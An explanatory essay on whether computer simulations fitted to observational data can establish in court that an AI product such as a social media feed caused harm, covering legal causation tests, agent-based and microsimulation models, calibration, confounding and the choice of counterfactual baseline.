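# Can a simulation fitted to observational data prove that an AI product caused harm?

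## What has to be proved, and what a simulation offers

People who sue a technology company, and regulators who act against one, usually have to show that its product caused harm. An expert can try to show this by building a computer model of the product's users, running it once with the product and once without, and treating the difference in results as the harm. The data behind such a model are mostly observational, which means they record what people did and what happened to them, and nobody decided at random who would use the product. Whether the difference can count as proof depends on what the law requires a party to prove, and on how much of the result comes from the modeller's initial assumptions.

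"AI product" here covers the recommendation feed of a social media service, a chatbot and the driving system of a driverless car. In each, software trained on data rather than programmed rule by rule chooses what a person encounters next, whether a video, a sentence or a turn of the wheel. The choice varies with the user and the moment, and the software changes with every update. Two people using the same feed therefore get different exposures, while two people taking the same tablet get roughly the same one. The three products differ most in how easily an injury can be traced to its cause. A crash happens at a known second, and the car keeps a log. A depression that deepens over two years of scrolling has no such moment, and school, family and friends could also have contributed to it. Lawsuits over social media have nonetheless reached judgment, including New Mexico's against Meta, the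 owner of Facebook and Instagram.

### The legal tests

Lawyers divide causation into two questions, general and specific. *Reference Guide on Medical Testimony* (Wong, Gostin and Cabrera, 2025) defines general causation as whether the defendant's product could have caused the plaintiff's injury. Specific causation is whether it did. (The guide is a chapter of the Federal Judicial Center's handbook for judges, *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (2025).) For example, peanuts can give some people a rash, so the answer to the general question is yes. The specific question is whether the peanuts in one diner's curry caused his rash, when he had also just changed his soap. Population research mostly helps answer the general question. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) makes this point about epidemiology, the study of disease in groups of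 people, and the same limitation applies to a simulated population.

Courts in the English-speaking world mostly use the but-for test to decide whether a defendant's conduct was in fact a cause of the harm. Under this test, the conduct was a cause if the victim would not have come to this harm without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls it by far the dominant explicit test in both tort, the law of civil wrongs, and criminal law. If a plumber leaves a joint loose and the kitchen floods, his carelessness caused the damage, because the floor would have stayed dry had he tightened the joint. His carelessness would not count as a cause if a river had flooded the kitchen that same night and would have ruined the floor anyway. The conduct need not be the only cause or even the largest one. A Massachusetts jury instruction, *Premises Liability* (2024), requires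 only that it was necessary to bring about the harm.

Some courts use a substantial-factor test instead. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a standard jury instruction, defines a substantial factor as one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. In most cases this test gives the same result as the but-for test, which the California instruction includes as an optional sentence. The results differ when several causes are each enough on their own to produce the harm. In an example from the Massachusetts instruction, two campers each leave a fire burning, and the fires join and destroy a hunting lodge that either would have destroyed alone. Under the but-for test, neither camper caused the loss, because the lodge would have burned without him. In such cases, California judges leave out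 the but-for sentence, and Massachusetts, which otherwise uses the but-for test, tells jurors that they need not apply it.

Running a simulation without the product applies the but-for test. Suppose a teenager uses two apps late at night, and either alone would have made her lose the same amount of sleep. Removing one app from the model leaves her sleep loss unchanged, so the simulation estimates that app's harm as zero, although a court might well treat both companies as causes.

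British law has a further exception for disease that builds up with the dose. Where a worker breathed in dust for years and the employer was at fault for only part of it, the employer is liable if that part materially contributed to the disease, as Lord Phillips explains in the UK Supreme Court's *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011).

In civil cases, all of this has to be proved on the balance of probabilities, which American lawyers call the preponderance of the evidence. This means the claim must be more likely true than not. Lord Simon of Glaisdale, quoted in a speech published by the UK Supreme Court, put it in 1974 as odds of at least 51 to 49. If a parcel disappears from a hallway that only two neighbours can enter, and nothing points to either of them, the case against each stands at fifty per cent and fails. Finding the parcel's torn address label in one neighbour's bin may be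 enough to raise the case against that neighbour above fifty per cent.

"Prove" means something weaker in a civil court than in a laboratory. Lord Phillips quotes a Scottish judge, Lord Prosser, who said that in the civil courts "what is held to be probable is treated as 'proved'". Lord Prosser added that a medical expert who found a hypothesis marginally probable would take that as a reason for further inquiry, whereas a court would treat the matter as settled. Wong and colleagues describe the same mismatch in the United States, where most courts read "reasonable medical certainty" as meaning no more than a preponderance of the evidence. A simulation can therefore help a claimant even if it falls well short of scientific proof. Lord Phillips accepts that, under this lower standard, some defendants will pay for damage they did not cause and some who did cause it will escape liability.

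### Four uses of a model

A party may offer a model to show that a product can cause harm at all. Simulation is weakest for this purpose, because a modeller simulating the effect of a feed on sleep has to write in a rule that connects the two. The run can show that the suggested mechanism, if assumed, would be enough to produce the pattern in the data. Manzo and Sage (2024), in *Perspectives on Causality*, argue that simulations can complement experiments and statistical studies by setting out explicitly how a cause might lead to its effect. But evidence that the rule holds among real people has to come from outside the simulation.

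A simulation is better suited to estimating how many people were harmed. *Health Impact Assessment for Second-Hand Smoke Exposure in Germany* simulated life courses to estimate how much heart disease, chronic lung disease and stroke is due to other people's smoke. Such an estimate assumes general causation and gives the scale of the harm, which is useful to a regulator or to a state suing on behalf of its residents.

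An injured claimant needs evidence that the product harmed her in particular. A simulated person with her age, school and hours of use represents everyone who shares those attributes, and some of them would have fallen ill without the product. Showing that the product caused her own injury therefore takes a further argument, which the simulation does not supply.

Finally, a model can put a price on a remedy. Economic damages, in the definition that Allen, Brain and Lacerda (2025), in *Reference Guide on Estimation of Economic Damages*, give, are a subtraction:

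damages = (the plaintiff's economic position had the harmful act not occurred) − (the plaintiff's actual economic position)

Accounts and pay slips can establish the second term, but no record exists of the first, so an expert has to construct it. Allen and colleagues add that the imagined world may differ from the real one only in the harmful act and its reasonably foreseeable economic consequences, with proper conduct by the defendant replacing the unlawful conduct. If the wrong was a failure to warn, the imagined world still contains the product, now with a warning, because removing the product altogether would measure the loss from a different wrong.

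How accurate a model must be depends on which of these purposes it is used for. An estimate that is off by a third may be good enough for an agency choosing between two rules, but useless to a claimant who must show that the probability of causation is above fifty per cent.

### Why parties turn to models

All four uses share a problem that no amount of data can remove. Measuring what a feed did to someone would require observing the same person both with and without it, but only one of those ever happens. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference. The standard way around it, as Manzo and Sage explain, is to assign people to two groups at random, so that the group without the exposure shows what would have happened to the other group without it. Because chance alone decides who is in which group, any systematic difference in outcomes can be attributed to the exposure.

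Researchers mostly cannot run such an experiment on a suspected harm. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) explains that researchers may not ethically expose people to something they believe to be dangerous, so studies of disease in human populations are observational, except for trials of medicines whose expected benefits outweigh their risks. Researchers can ask volunteers to give up an app for a month, but a month is short for an injury that takes years to develop, and the version of the product that caused the injury may no longer exist by the time a lawsuit begins.

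Nearly universal exposure makes the observational route harder as well. If 95 pupils in a year group of 100 use an app, the comparison depends on the other five, who may be unusual. Their parents may be strict, or short of money, or worried about a child who is already unwell. A background factor like this that influences both exposure and outcome is called a confounder, and it can create a difference the app did not cause or hide a real effect. The five also spend their days with the 95. If the app changed how the whole year group talks and sleeps, it affected them too, and comparing users with non-users will miss that part of the effect. Randomising individual pupils would not solve this, because the method assumes that one person's exposure does not affect other people's outcomes. Manzo and Sage consider that assumption highly implausible in most of the settings social scientists study.

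Modellers outside the company also have limited access to data. The company has logs of what each user saw and for how long, and the results of any experiments it ran on its own design. Outsiders often have only a survey in which teenagers guess at their daily hours. A lawsuit can force the company to disclose some of its records, but until it does, modellers fill the gap with estimates. Government agencies have long been in a similar position. *Policy Issues Associated with Using Simulation to Assess Environmental Impacts* (Uchitel and Tanana, 2014) describes how American environmental agencies, which Congress has ordered to base decisions on science, use models to cope with limited information. It also cites a legal scholar's warning that competing models, or one model applied in different ways, can yield starkly different predictions about the same decision. Missing data are a good explanation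 of why a party offers a model, but they don't make the model accurate.

### What goes in, what the computer does, what comes out

The easiest relevant model to picture is the individual-level health simulation, or microsimulation. It starts with a made-up population and a set of risks. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* (Squires, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes how modellers build the population to match a real one, giving each simulated person an age, a social position, a body mass index and so on. The numbers come from many sources; *The Population Health Model (POHEM)*, an account of a Canadian model, lists surveys, administrative databases, vital statistics and the census. The computer then moves each person forward one step at a time, often a year, and draws a random number to decide whether they fall ill, recover or die. It stops at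 a set outcome or after a set time, and combines the individual histories into a result for the population. One recent example, *Cost-effectiveness analysis of intensive and emerging rehabilitation therapies in children*, follows 100,000 hypothetical people with cerebral palsy through 30 yearly steps, in which they move between three levels of mobility and death.

In an invented example, a computer simulates 10,000 teenagers whose yearly risk of depression is assumed to be 3 per cent with a certain feed and 2 per cent without it. For each teenager, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1. In the run with the feed, a number below 0.03 means that the teenager becomes depressed, and about 300 do. In the run without the feed, the threshold is 0.02 and about 200 become depressed, so the feed "caused" about 100 cases. But that figure is just 10,000 × (0.03 − 0.02). The one-point increase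 in risk was an assumption, and the simulation did not test it. A simulation is useful for doing the arithmetic when risks differ by age, sex and past illness and compound over many years.

Monte Carlo simulation means repeating a calculation many times with randomly drawn inputs to get a range of results instead of a single figure. In about nineteen repetitions out of twenty, the 100 cases above would come out between roughly 55 and 145 through chance alone. The modeller can also treat the added risk as uncertain and draw a new value for each repetition, for example between zero and two percentage points. The results then range from about no cases to about 200. This distribution reflects only the uncertainties the modeller included, although it can look like a full account of them. If the feed has no effect on depression but every repetition assumes that it has some, running more repetitions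 will not reveal the mistake.

In an agent-based model, the simulated people, or agents, also influence one another. Tracy, Cerdá and Keyes (2018), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Public Health*, define it as a method in which agents with specified characteristics interact with each other and their surroundings according to predefined rules. The modeller supplies the population and the rules, and the computer simulates how the agents act, respond and adapt. The resulting group pattern may differ from the sum of the members' separate behaviour. One of their examples, SimDrink, simulates people aged 18 to 25 on a night out. Groups of friends choose between public and private venues and decide when to go home. The researchers compared verbal aggression, among other harms, under policies such as later public transport or a cut-off time for entering bars. They could check whether a policy only moved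 harm from bars to private homes, which a model without interaction between drinkers would have missed.

A model with interacting agents suits a case about social media because a feed works through what other people post, and such a model can represent harm to the five pupils who never had an account. But it also needs more rules that someone has to vouch for. In another model that Tracy and colleagues review, of eating habits in New York City, the researchers assumed that an education campaign would increase the influence of healthy friends on food choices by 10 per cent, and the simulated New Yorkers ate a lot more fruit and vegetables. The model calculated how far a change of that size would spread through networks of friends, but the result is not evidence that a real campaign would increase that influence.

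Critics conclude that agent-based models rest entirely on assumptions and that we can learn from them only about their own artificial worlds. Manzo and Sage answer that experiments and statistical studies also depend on untestable assumptions, and that modellers can base a simulation's rules on theory and measurement. They are right on both counts, but a simulation relies more heavily on its assumptions than a randomised experiment does. Random assignment balances the two groups in an experiment, on average, even for influences nobody has thought of, whereas a simulation can account only for the influences its author included. Many of its rules also need numbers that nobody has measured directly, such as how strongly one teenager's mood affects a friend's. Modellers commonly set these by calibration, adjusting the unknown values until the model's output matches the observed data.

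## Fitting the model to data, and what the fit leaves open

Suppose a survey of 2,000 app users finds that 300 of the 1,000 heavy users and 200 of the 1,000 light users are depressed. To simulate the app's effect, an expert needs to know how much heavy use adds to a person's risk of depression. The survey measured only app use and depression, not that effect, so the expert has to set the value by calibration. *Large Population Models* (2025) explains that more than one set of values may be compatible with the observed data. Most of the problems with using calibrated models as evidence come from this.

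### Calibration step by step

A widely used method is approximate Bayesian computation (ABC). *Validation and Inference of Agent Based Models* (2021) gives its simplest version, rejection sampling, as a short algorithm. For the app survey it would go like this:

1. The expert writes the rules. Here every simulated person has a base risk of depression, b, and heavy users have an added risk, d, on top of it.
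2. She chooses a prior for each unknown number, which is a statement of how likely each value seems before she looks at the data. Say b can be anything from 0 to 50 per cent and d anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, all equally likely.
3. The computer draws a pair of values from the priors and simulates 2,000 people. With b at 22 per cent and d at 4 points, one run might produce 262 depressed heavy users and 217 depressed light users.
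4. It measures the distance between the simulated survey and the real one. Adding the two misses, 38 and 17, gives 55.
5. It keeps the pair if the distance is below a tolerance that the expert has chosen, say 20. This pair goes in the bin. A later draw, with b at 20.5 per cent and d at 9 points, produces 297 and 204, a distance of 7, and stays.

After many thousands of draws, the accepted pairs cluster around a base risk of 20 per cent and an added risk of 10 points, with d mostly between 6 and 14. Their spread approximates the posterior distribution, the range of values that remain believable after seeing the data. Other versions of ABC keep more draws and give more weight to those that match the data more closely.

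Some of the expert's choices are hard to see in that result. A prior for d that starts at zero rules out a protective effect before anyone looks at the survey. The rules in step 1 matter even more, because they assume that only the app, apart from chance, can make heavy users more depressed than light users. A run can therefore match the survey only if the app is harmful, and ABC only estimates the size of the harm.

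For a model this small, a statistician could skip the simulation and write down the likelihood, a formula for how probable the data are under each pair of values. Agent-based models rarely have a likelihood that anyone can calculate, and ABC suits them because it only requires running the model. *Generalized Machine Learning for Fast Calibration of Agent-Based Epidemic Models* (2025) warns that the computing time can become prohibitive for epidemic models, particularly when modellers have to recalibrate for each place or policy. One remedy is to first rule out parameter values that are very unlikely to fit the data. In *Improving Policy-Oriented Agent-Based Modeling with History Matching* (2025), the modellers did this in four rounds, then ran ABC on the remaining values, using a fast statistical approximation of the full simulation, until the output resembled the recorded diagnoses and deaths.

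### Two causes, one table

Call the model above Model A and give it its best values, so that heavy use raises the risk from 20 to 30 per cent. With light use instead, 200 of the heavy users would have been depressed, so 100 of the 500 cases are due to heavy use. That share, 20 per cent, is the attributable fraction. (The baseline here is light use; a world without the app would be a different comparison.)

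In Model B, some people are vulnerable to depression, perhaps because it runs in the family. Sixty per cent of them are depressed however much they use the app, compared with 10 per cent of everyone else. Vulnerable people also use the app more, maybe because they lie awake and want company, so they make up 40 per cent of heavy users but only 20 per cent of light users.

| | Heavy users (1,000) | Light users (1,000) |
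|---|---|---|
| Depressed in the survey | 300 | 200 |
| Model A | 200 anyway + 100 from heavy use | 200 anyway |
| Model B | 240 of 400 vulnerable + 60 of 600 others | 120 of 200 vulnerable + 80 of 800 others |

Both models reproduce the survey exactly. Under Model B, the app caused none of the 500 cases, so cutting everyone's use would change nothing.

Models between these, and some outside their range, fit the survey equally well. If vulnerable people make up 30 per cent of the heavy users, vulnerability accounts for 250 cases among them and the app has to add 50 to reach 300. If they make up half, vulnerability alone would produce 350 cases, and the model gives 300 only if the app prevents 50. A survey of two million people that asked the same two questions could not distinguish between these models either.

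*Automatic Differentiation of Agent-Based Models* (2025) says that several parameter configurations often reproduce the available data. Valogianni and Padmanabhan call this equifinality in *Causal ABMs* and give the example of news sharing on a social network. People may share a story because their friends resemble them or because an influential account posted it, and different patterns of interaction, all consistent with theory, could generate the same stream of posts. *Causal ABMs* suggests that researchers look for a set of plausible causal models instead of a single best one, but an expert witness has an incentive to present only one.

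More data can sometimes settle the matter, if they are of a new kind. *Multi-objective Bayesian inference in an agent-based model of zebrafish patterns* (2026) used ABC to estimate two parameters that govern how pigment cells form in the fish's skin. Fitting the model to one pattern at a time, such as the stripes of a normal adult, was not enough to determine the two values. Fitting it to four comparisons at once was enough, because each ruled out values that the others allowed. But the zebrafish researchers could draw on mutant fish with different patterns, and on rough knowledge of how the patterns form. For the app survey, the equivalent would be a measure of vulnerability taken before people started using the app.

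Even a simple model's parameters can be hard to recover from data. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) reports this difficulty for a basic model of how opinions shift when people listen only to those who already roughly agree with them. The paper concludes that builders of more complicated economic and biological models should be worried.

Software designed to learn causes from data has the same limit. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test such software, describes two artificial systems that generate identical observational data but give different answers about what would have happened otherwise. The researchers built both systems, so they knew the right answers. When they trained a causal learning program on data from each, its average error was 0.158 on the first system and 0.583 on the second. The program had apparently learned the first system's structure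 both times.

Knowledge from outside the data can help decide between models that fit equally well. *Counterfactual Predictions in Scientific Emulators Without Controlled Experiments* (2026) explains that a flexible model can fit everything that happened and still assign the response to the wrong input. The paper proposes supplying a known mechanism for how the input enters the system and learning only the later steps from observation. This looks feasible for a driverless car, since engineers know how a braking command slows a vehicle, but nobody has an equally good equation for how a video affects a fourteen-year-old's mood.

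Even an experiment would not show how a particular user of a product would have fared without it. *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework* (2026) compares two simulators of a medical treatment. Both exactly match the results of treated and untreated patients, and no possible data could distinguish them. In one, the treatment benefits patients broadly; in the other, it harms nearly 40 per cent of them. The simulators differ only in how they pair each patient's outcome with treatment to the same patient's outcome without it, and nobody can observe both outcomes. This matters a great deal to a single claimant, though hardly at all to an agency interested in averages.

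### What the error bars cover

Experts usually attach a range to an estimate, and Monte Carlo simulation is a common way to get one. For Model A, the computer draws a believable true risk for heavy users, p₁, given 300 cases in a sample of 1,000. Most draws fall between 27 and 33 per cent. It does the same for light users and gets a p₀ that is mostly between 17.5 and 22.5 per cent. Because the two groups are the same size, the attributable fraction is

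attributable fraction = (p₁ − p₀) / (p₁ + p₀)

and the computer works this out, draws again and repeats the whole thing 10,000 times. About 95 per cent of the results lie between roughly 12 and 27 per cent.

Model A gives an estimate of 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 12 to 27, but Model B fits the survey just as well and gives zero. The interval excludes zero because all 10,000 repetitions used Model A's rules. They sampled the parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values of p₁ and p₀, but not the structural uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the rules and causal arrows are right. A juror who hears Model A's estimate and interval will naturally think that zero has been ruled out. A bigger survey makes the interval more misleading, because with a hundred times as many people it shrinks to about 19.3 to 20.7 per cent while Model B still fits.

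The expert could let the computer pick one of the two models at random before each repetition. At even odds, half of the results would be zero and the other half would cluster around 20 per cent. That is more honest, but the expert needs a basis for the odds. *Parameter Calibration in Crowd Simulation Models using Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020) describes one possible basis. If a modeller runs ABC on two models with the same data and tolerance, the ratio of their acceptance rates approximates the Bayes factor, a standard measure of how strongly the data favour one model over the other. But with the values in the table, Models A and B produce any given survey result with exactly the same probability, so the Bayes factor is one and the expert's initial odds don't change.

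If the expert fixes none of the values in advance, Model B has four unknowns and Model A has two. ABC tends to penalise extra unknowns, because a model with more of them has more of its draws rejected. It would therefore probably favour Model A for being simpler, which is not evidence about whether vulnerable people spend more time on the app.

### The g-formula

The tie between Models A and B breaks as soon as somebody measures vulnerability. An analyst can then compare heavy and light users among the vulnerable, do the same among everyone else, and average the results according to how common each group is. In symbols, with A for the exposure, L for the measured confounder and Y = 1 for depression:

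P(Y = 1 if everyone had exposure a) = Σ over l of P(Y = 1 | A = a, L = l) × P(L = l)

If Model B is true, 600 of the 2,000 people are vulnerable, so the sum for heavy use is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.25. The sum for light use is the same, so the apparent effect disappears. If Model A is true, the ten-point gap remains in both groups.

Real exposures go on for months, which creates a harder problem. A teenager who sleeps badly scrolls more, and scrolling makes her sleep worse. Sleep is therefore a confounder and also one of the routes by which the app might do harm. An ordinary regression that adjusts for sleep removes part of the effect, and one that leaves it out mixes the effect with its causes. The g-formula handles this by going through time in order. For two months it reads:

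P(Y = 1 if exposure were a₀, then a₁) = Σ over l₀, l₁ of P(Y = 1 | a₀, l₀, a₁, l₁) × P(l₁ | a₀, l₀) × P(l₀)

The middle factor lets the first month's scrolling affect the second month's sleep. The formula has no factor for how likely people were to scroll because the analyst sets the exposure herself, which breaks the link from poor sleep to more use. With many months and variables, the sum is too long to write out. In the parametric version, the analyst fits a regression for each variable given the past, uses Monte Carlo simulation to generate artificial people month by month under each exposure plan, and compares their risks.

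So the parametric g-formula is itself a simulation, very similar to a microsimulation without interaction, except that the analyst estimates all of its numbers from one set of data on the population in question. The method still requires that she has measured every important confounder and that her regressions have the right form. *gfoRmula*, which describes a software package for the method, lists alternative estimators that agree with it in principle but may give different answers when some of the regressions are wrong. An opposing expert could reasonably ask for an analysis using one of them.

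Lu, Picciotto and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating natural course performance in parametric g-formula*, show how much an estimated effect can depend on the mathematical form of the regressions. They studied 9,288 workers at a Detroit car plant and estimated how a limit on exposure to metalworking fluids would have changed deaths from cardiovascular disease. They tried 20 sets of regressions with different forms, and checked each set by simulating the workers without the limit and comparing the result with the real records. In 17 of the 20, the simulated deaths matched the real ones well, yet the estimated effect of the limit across all 20 ranged from an 8 per cent fall in risk to a 4 per cent rise. The sets that also reproduced everything else, including exposure and employment year by year, agreed much more closely, with falls of 2 to 4 per cent by age 60.

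Matching the outcome was therefore a weak test, although it is the usual one. Of 86 published studies that Lu and colleagues reviewed, only 29 per cent reported the comparison for every variable at every time. They note that a researcher could try many sets and publish only the one with the largest effect. In their own data, the simulated exposures from that set drifted noticeably from the records. A paid expert has more reason than most researchers to choose a set this way, so a court could ask for all the sets the expert tried.

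A modeller can also combine the two methods, using the g-formula to produce the figures that a simulation has to match. Murray, Robins and colleagues (2017), in *Using Observational Data to Calibrate Simulation Models*, did this for an established American simulation of HIV patients. They used patient records to estimate how many people would die or develop AIDS within seven years if they started treatment at once, somewhat later or late. They then adjusted two multipliers in the simulation that had little evidence behind them. These set how much being on treatment reduces the risks of infection and of death from AIDS, beyond its effect on the patient's virus level and immune-cell count. The simulation's builders had set both to 1, meaning no extra benefit, after talking to clinicians.

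With those values, the simulation matched the death rates of patients whose follow-up began in 1996–1999 under all three plans, but it predicted too many deaths for later patients. Murray and colleagues then tried 36 combinations of values. Several matched the survival curves well for people who started treatment at once or fairly early, but none did for people who started late. They chose 0.2 for infections and 0.1 for deaths, which makes treatment far more effective than the original values did. Care had changed between the two periods, so the original values may have been right for the earlier patients. Similarly, a model that fits the 2021 version of a feed may be wrong about the 2024 version.

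Calibrating a simulation to g-formula estimates is better than calibrating it to raw totals, because the g-formula estimates are of causal quantities. But the simulation then depends on the assumptions behind those estimates. If the patient records lack an important confounder, the bias in the estimates passes into the calibrated model, and searching for better parameter values will not remove it.

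### The dispute over agent-based models

Some researchers hoped that simulation could get around the fundamental problem of causal inference, because the same simulated people can be observed both with and without an exposure. *Social network analysis and agent-based modeling in social epidemiology* made this case in 2012. Writing about simulated online communities in *From Plausible to Causal* (2026), Goyal, Chandrasekharan and colleagues agree that such a comparison is a true experiment, but only within the simulated world. They would label the results "simulator-conditional causal estimates", which seems about right.

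Epidemiologists argued over this in 2015. Brandon Marshall and Sandro Galea proposed agent-based models as a tool for causal inference, especially where people affect one another. Miguel Hernán responded with a commentary. Arnold, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *DAG-informed regression modelling, agent-based modelling and microsimulation modelling*, summarise him as saying that agent-based models rely more on theory, while standard statistical methods rely more on data.

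Hernán then worked with Eleanor Murray and others to study the errors this reliance can cause. *A Comparison of Agent-Based Models and the Parametric G-Formula for Causal Inference* (Murray, Hernán and colleagues, 2017) used artificial populations, so the true answers were known. An earlier conference version, *Causal Inference Using Agent-Based Models and the Parametric G-Formula* (Murray, Robins and colleagues, 2015), describes the design. It used three simulated groups of 100,000 people with HIV. The groups had the same causal structure and differed only in the prevalence of an unknown factor linked to death and of a known confounder that changed over time. The researchers estimated deaths over 12 months if doctors treated people as they had in the data, treated everyone continuously, or treated nobody. Because the treatment was designed to have no effect, a correct method should find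 the same death rate under all three strategies.

Both the g-formula and the simulation passed when all their inputs came from the group in question. But whenever any of the simulation's inputs came from another group, it gave the wrong death rate and often showed an effect for a treatment that had none, even when its causal arrows were correct.

Combining numbers from different studies can make a simulation show an effect that doesn't exist. Suppose an app harms nobody, but 30 per cent of teenagers are depressed in one city and 20 per cent in another because the first has lost its main employer. If a modeller takes the risk for heavy users from a study in the first city and the risk for light users from a study in the second, heavy use of the app will appear to raise the risk of depression by ten percentage points. Health modellers routinely combine sources, and *Causal evidence in health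 decision making* notes that the studies they use often report an association without claiming that it is causal. The simulation still calculates outcomes as if it were.

Arnold and colleagues reasonably object that the comparison's "agent-based model" was closer to a microsimulation, because the simulated patients did not influence one another. Agent-based models are meant to represent such interaction, which standard methods usually assume does not occur.

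How much interaction changes the estimate will vary from case to case. Mooney, Shev and colleagues (2022), in *G-Computation and Agent-Based Modeling for Social Epidemiology*, used data on 2,282 adults in the New York area to estimate how far several policies would reduce post-traumatic stress disorder. For extra income for a fifth of poorer residents, the g-formula gave a reduction in risk of 1.55 per cent, with an interval from 0.40 to 2.12. An agent-based model without interaction replicated the g-formula's findings. Letting violence between agents affect the outcome lowered the figure to 1.47, while adding neighbourhood effects instead raised it to 1.58. Both changes are much smaller than the statistical uncertainty, and each addition required further assumptions. Interaction may well matter more on a social network, which is designed for contact between users, but that would need to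 be demonstrated.

The objection also doesn't refute the finding about borrowed inputs, since an agent-based model needs even more numbers than a microsimulation. Marshall and Murray later worked together on *Emulating Target Trials to Improve Causal Inference From Agent-Based Models* (Murray, Marshall and Buchanan, 2021), which recommends designing an agent-based model around the randomised trial that the researchers would have liked to run. This makes them state which effect they want to estimate and which assumptions they need, including those for applying one population's results to another.

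### Right in total, wrong in detail

A model can also match a national total and be badly wrong about the places and people that make it up. Hesam, Pijpers and colleagues (2024), in *Country-Wide Agent-Based Epidemiological Modeling Using 17 Million Individual-Level Microdata*, simulated the first wave of Covid-19 in the Netherlands with one agent for each inhabitant. They calibrated the model to national hospital admissions, and it followed the national curve closely. With a made-up population, the model produced a wave of admissions in Eindhoven, Groningen and The Hague, but the numbers for each city were wrong.

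The researchers then replaced the made-up people with individual records from the national statistics office, but still calibrated the model to the national figures. The error fell by 36 per cent in Eindhoven, 23 per cent in Groningen and 48 per cent in The Hague. The improvement came from better information about who lived where and with whom, which the national curve does not contain.

A model of an app that matches the national rate of teenage depression could still be wrong about one school or age group, or, at a finer level, about a single claimant. The company's own logs are the individual records that would help most.

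## Running the world without the product

Once a model fits the data, the expert uses it to estimate what would have happened without the product. She keeps the fitted parameters, removes only the product, runs the model again and subtracts one result from the other.

Mu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Counterfactual Prediction in Epidemic Time Series with Time-Varying Interventions*, simulated Covid-19 in 158 American counties with and without a change in policy. They fitted an agent-based model to each county's recorded cases by adjusting each week's infection rate, the share of infections that were officially counted, and the share of people infected at the start. They then kept these values, reversed the policy on workplace closures and simulated the same 168 days again. The difference in cases between the two simulations was the effect of the policy.

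The difference between the two runs depends partly on chance. In the earlier example of 10,000 teenagers whose risk of depression is 3 per cent with a feed and 2 per cent without it, two separate runs could differ by about 55 to 145 cases. A programmer can reduce this variation by giving each teenager the same random number in both runs. Then only teenagers whose number falls between 0.02 and 0.03 have different outcomes, and the range narrows to about 80 to 120 cases.

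### Choosing the other world

"Without the product" can mean several things. Take Model A from the app survey, in which heavy use raises the risk of depression from 20 to 30 per cent, and accept for now that it is true. Of the 2,000 users, 500 are depressed. The number of cases the model attributes to the company depends on the world the expert compares this with:

| Alternative world | What changes | Cases avoided |
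|---|---|---|
| The app carries an honest warning | 100 of the 1,000 heavy users cut back to light use | 10 |
| The app has a safer design | 400 heavy users cut back | 40 |
| Everyone uses the app lightly | All 1,000 heavy users cut back | 100 |
| The app does not exist | Everyone stops | Unknown, because the survey covered only users |

As with economic damages, the legal claim should determine which row applies. If the company's only wrong was a failure to warn, the answer is 10. Experts in tobacco suits likewise had to model a world in which the industry behaved honestly, rather than one without cigarettes. The results for the warning and the safer design also depend on how many people would have cut back, which the survey cannot show.

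The choice of baseline decided a large case about Hurricane Katrina. In 1968 the US Army Corps of Engineers finished a shipping channel between New Orleans and the Gulf of Mexico. At about the same time, it began building levees along the channel's banks under a separate programme to protect the city from floods. In 2005 the storm broke through those levees and flooded St. Bernard Parish and the Lower Ninth Ward. Property owners argued that the channel had made the flood worse because it had let in salt water that killed protective marshes, its banks had eroded, and it had funnelled the storm surge towards them. They said the government had in effect taken their property and owed them compensation under the Constitution. The trial court agreed and awarded $5.46 million for a set of test properties.

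A federal appeals court reversed the decision. In *St. Bernard Parish Government v. United States*, Judge Dyk (2018) explained that the owners had compared the real flood with a world that had the levees but no channel. This kind of claim required a comparison with a world in which the government had done nothing about the flood risk at all, so it had to exclude the levees too. Without them, the same houses might have flooded just as badly or worse. The owners had the burden of proof but offered no evidence on that point. Judge Dyk wrote that they had "addressed the wrong question", so the court didn't need to decide whether they were right about the channel.

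According to the government's evidence, without the channel, properties east of Paris Road would have flooded almost exactly as they did, while the water west of it would have peaked one to three feet lower. So even the owners' preferred comparison might have helped only some of them.

Other owners had sued over the same flood in tort, with a different baseline. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2018), the trial judge accepted their expert's model of a world in which the Corps had armoured the channel's banks against erosion before 1975. The levees would then have lost less height, faced weaker waves, and held. These owners also lost on appeal, but on the ground that the government was immune from their claim. The safer-design baseline suited their complaint of careless upkeep. Dyk notes that a failure to maintain the channel might support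 a tort claim but not a claim that the government had taken property.

Five years later, in *Ideker Farms, Inc. v. US* (2023), the same appeals court left earlier flood works in the comparison. About 370 farm owners and businesses along the Missouri River blamed repeated flooding on changes the Corps had made from 2004 to restore wildlife habitat. The government wanted to use the river before it had dams and levees as the baseline. The judges chose the river as it was just before 2004, because the protective works were decades older than the harmful changes and nobody had contemplated those changes when Congress approved the works. LSU Law's *Court Recognizes Reliance Interest in Federal Flood Control Projects* presents this as a rejection of the reasoning in the Katrina case, although the opinion treats the two situations as distinct.

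A social media company could try an argument like the government's. Suppose a claimant's expert removes autoplay from the simulated app but keeps the company's content moderators and bedtime reminders. The company might reply that a world without its conduct would lack those protections too. The flood rulings concern compensation for taken property, and a court hearing a tort claim need not follow them. Still, running the model both with and without the protections takes little extra work, and an expert who has run only one version may have no relevant estimate if the judge prefers the other.

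### What users would do instead

If the app disappeared, its users would do something else with the time. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 heavy users would switch to an equally harmful rival app, and the other 300 would cut back to the equivalent of light use. Removing the app would then avoid 30 cases instead of 100. If the rival raised the risk by 15 percentage points over light use, compared with 10 for the original app, the 700 people who switched would have 105 extra cases. That is five more than the 100 extra cases with the original app, so in this simulation the original app prevents five cases.

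An experiment in which volunteers give up the app would not give a reliable estimate of how many users would switch to a rival if the app did not exist. A volunteer's friends are still on the app, so she has little reason to join a rival where she knows nobody. If the app vanished for everyone, the whole group might move together. The expert has to estimate switching from other evidence, such as what users did when a service closed or a government blocked it, and should show how the simulation's result changes with that estimate.

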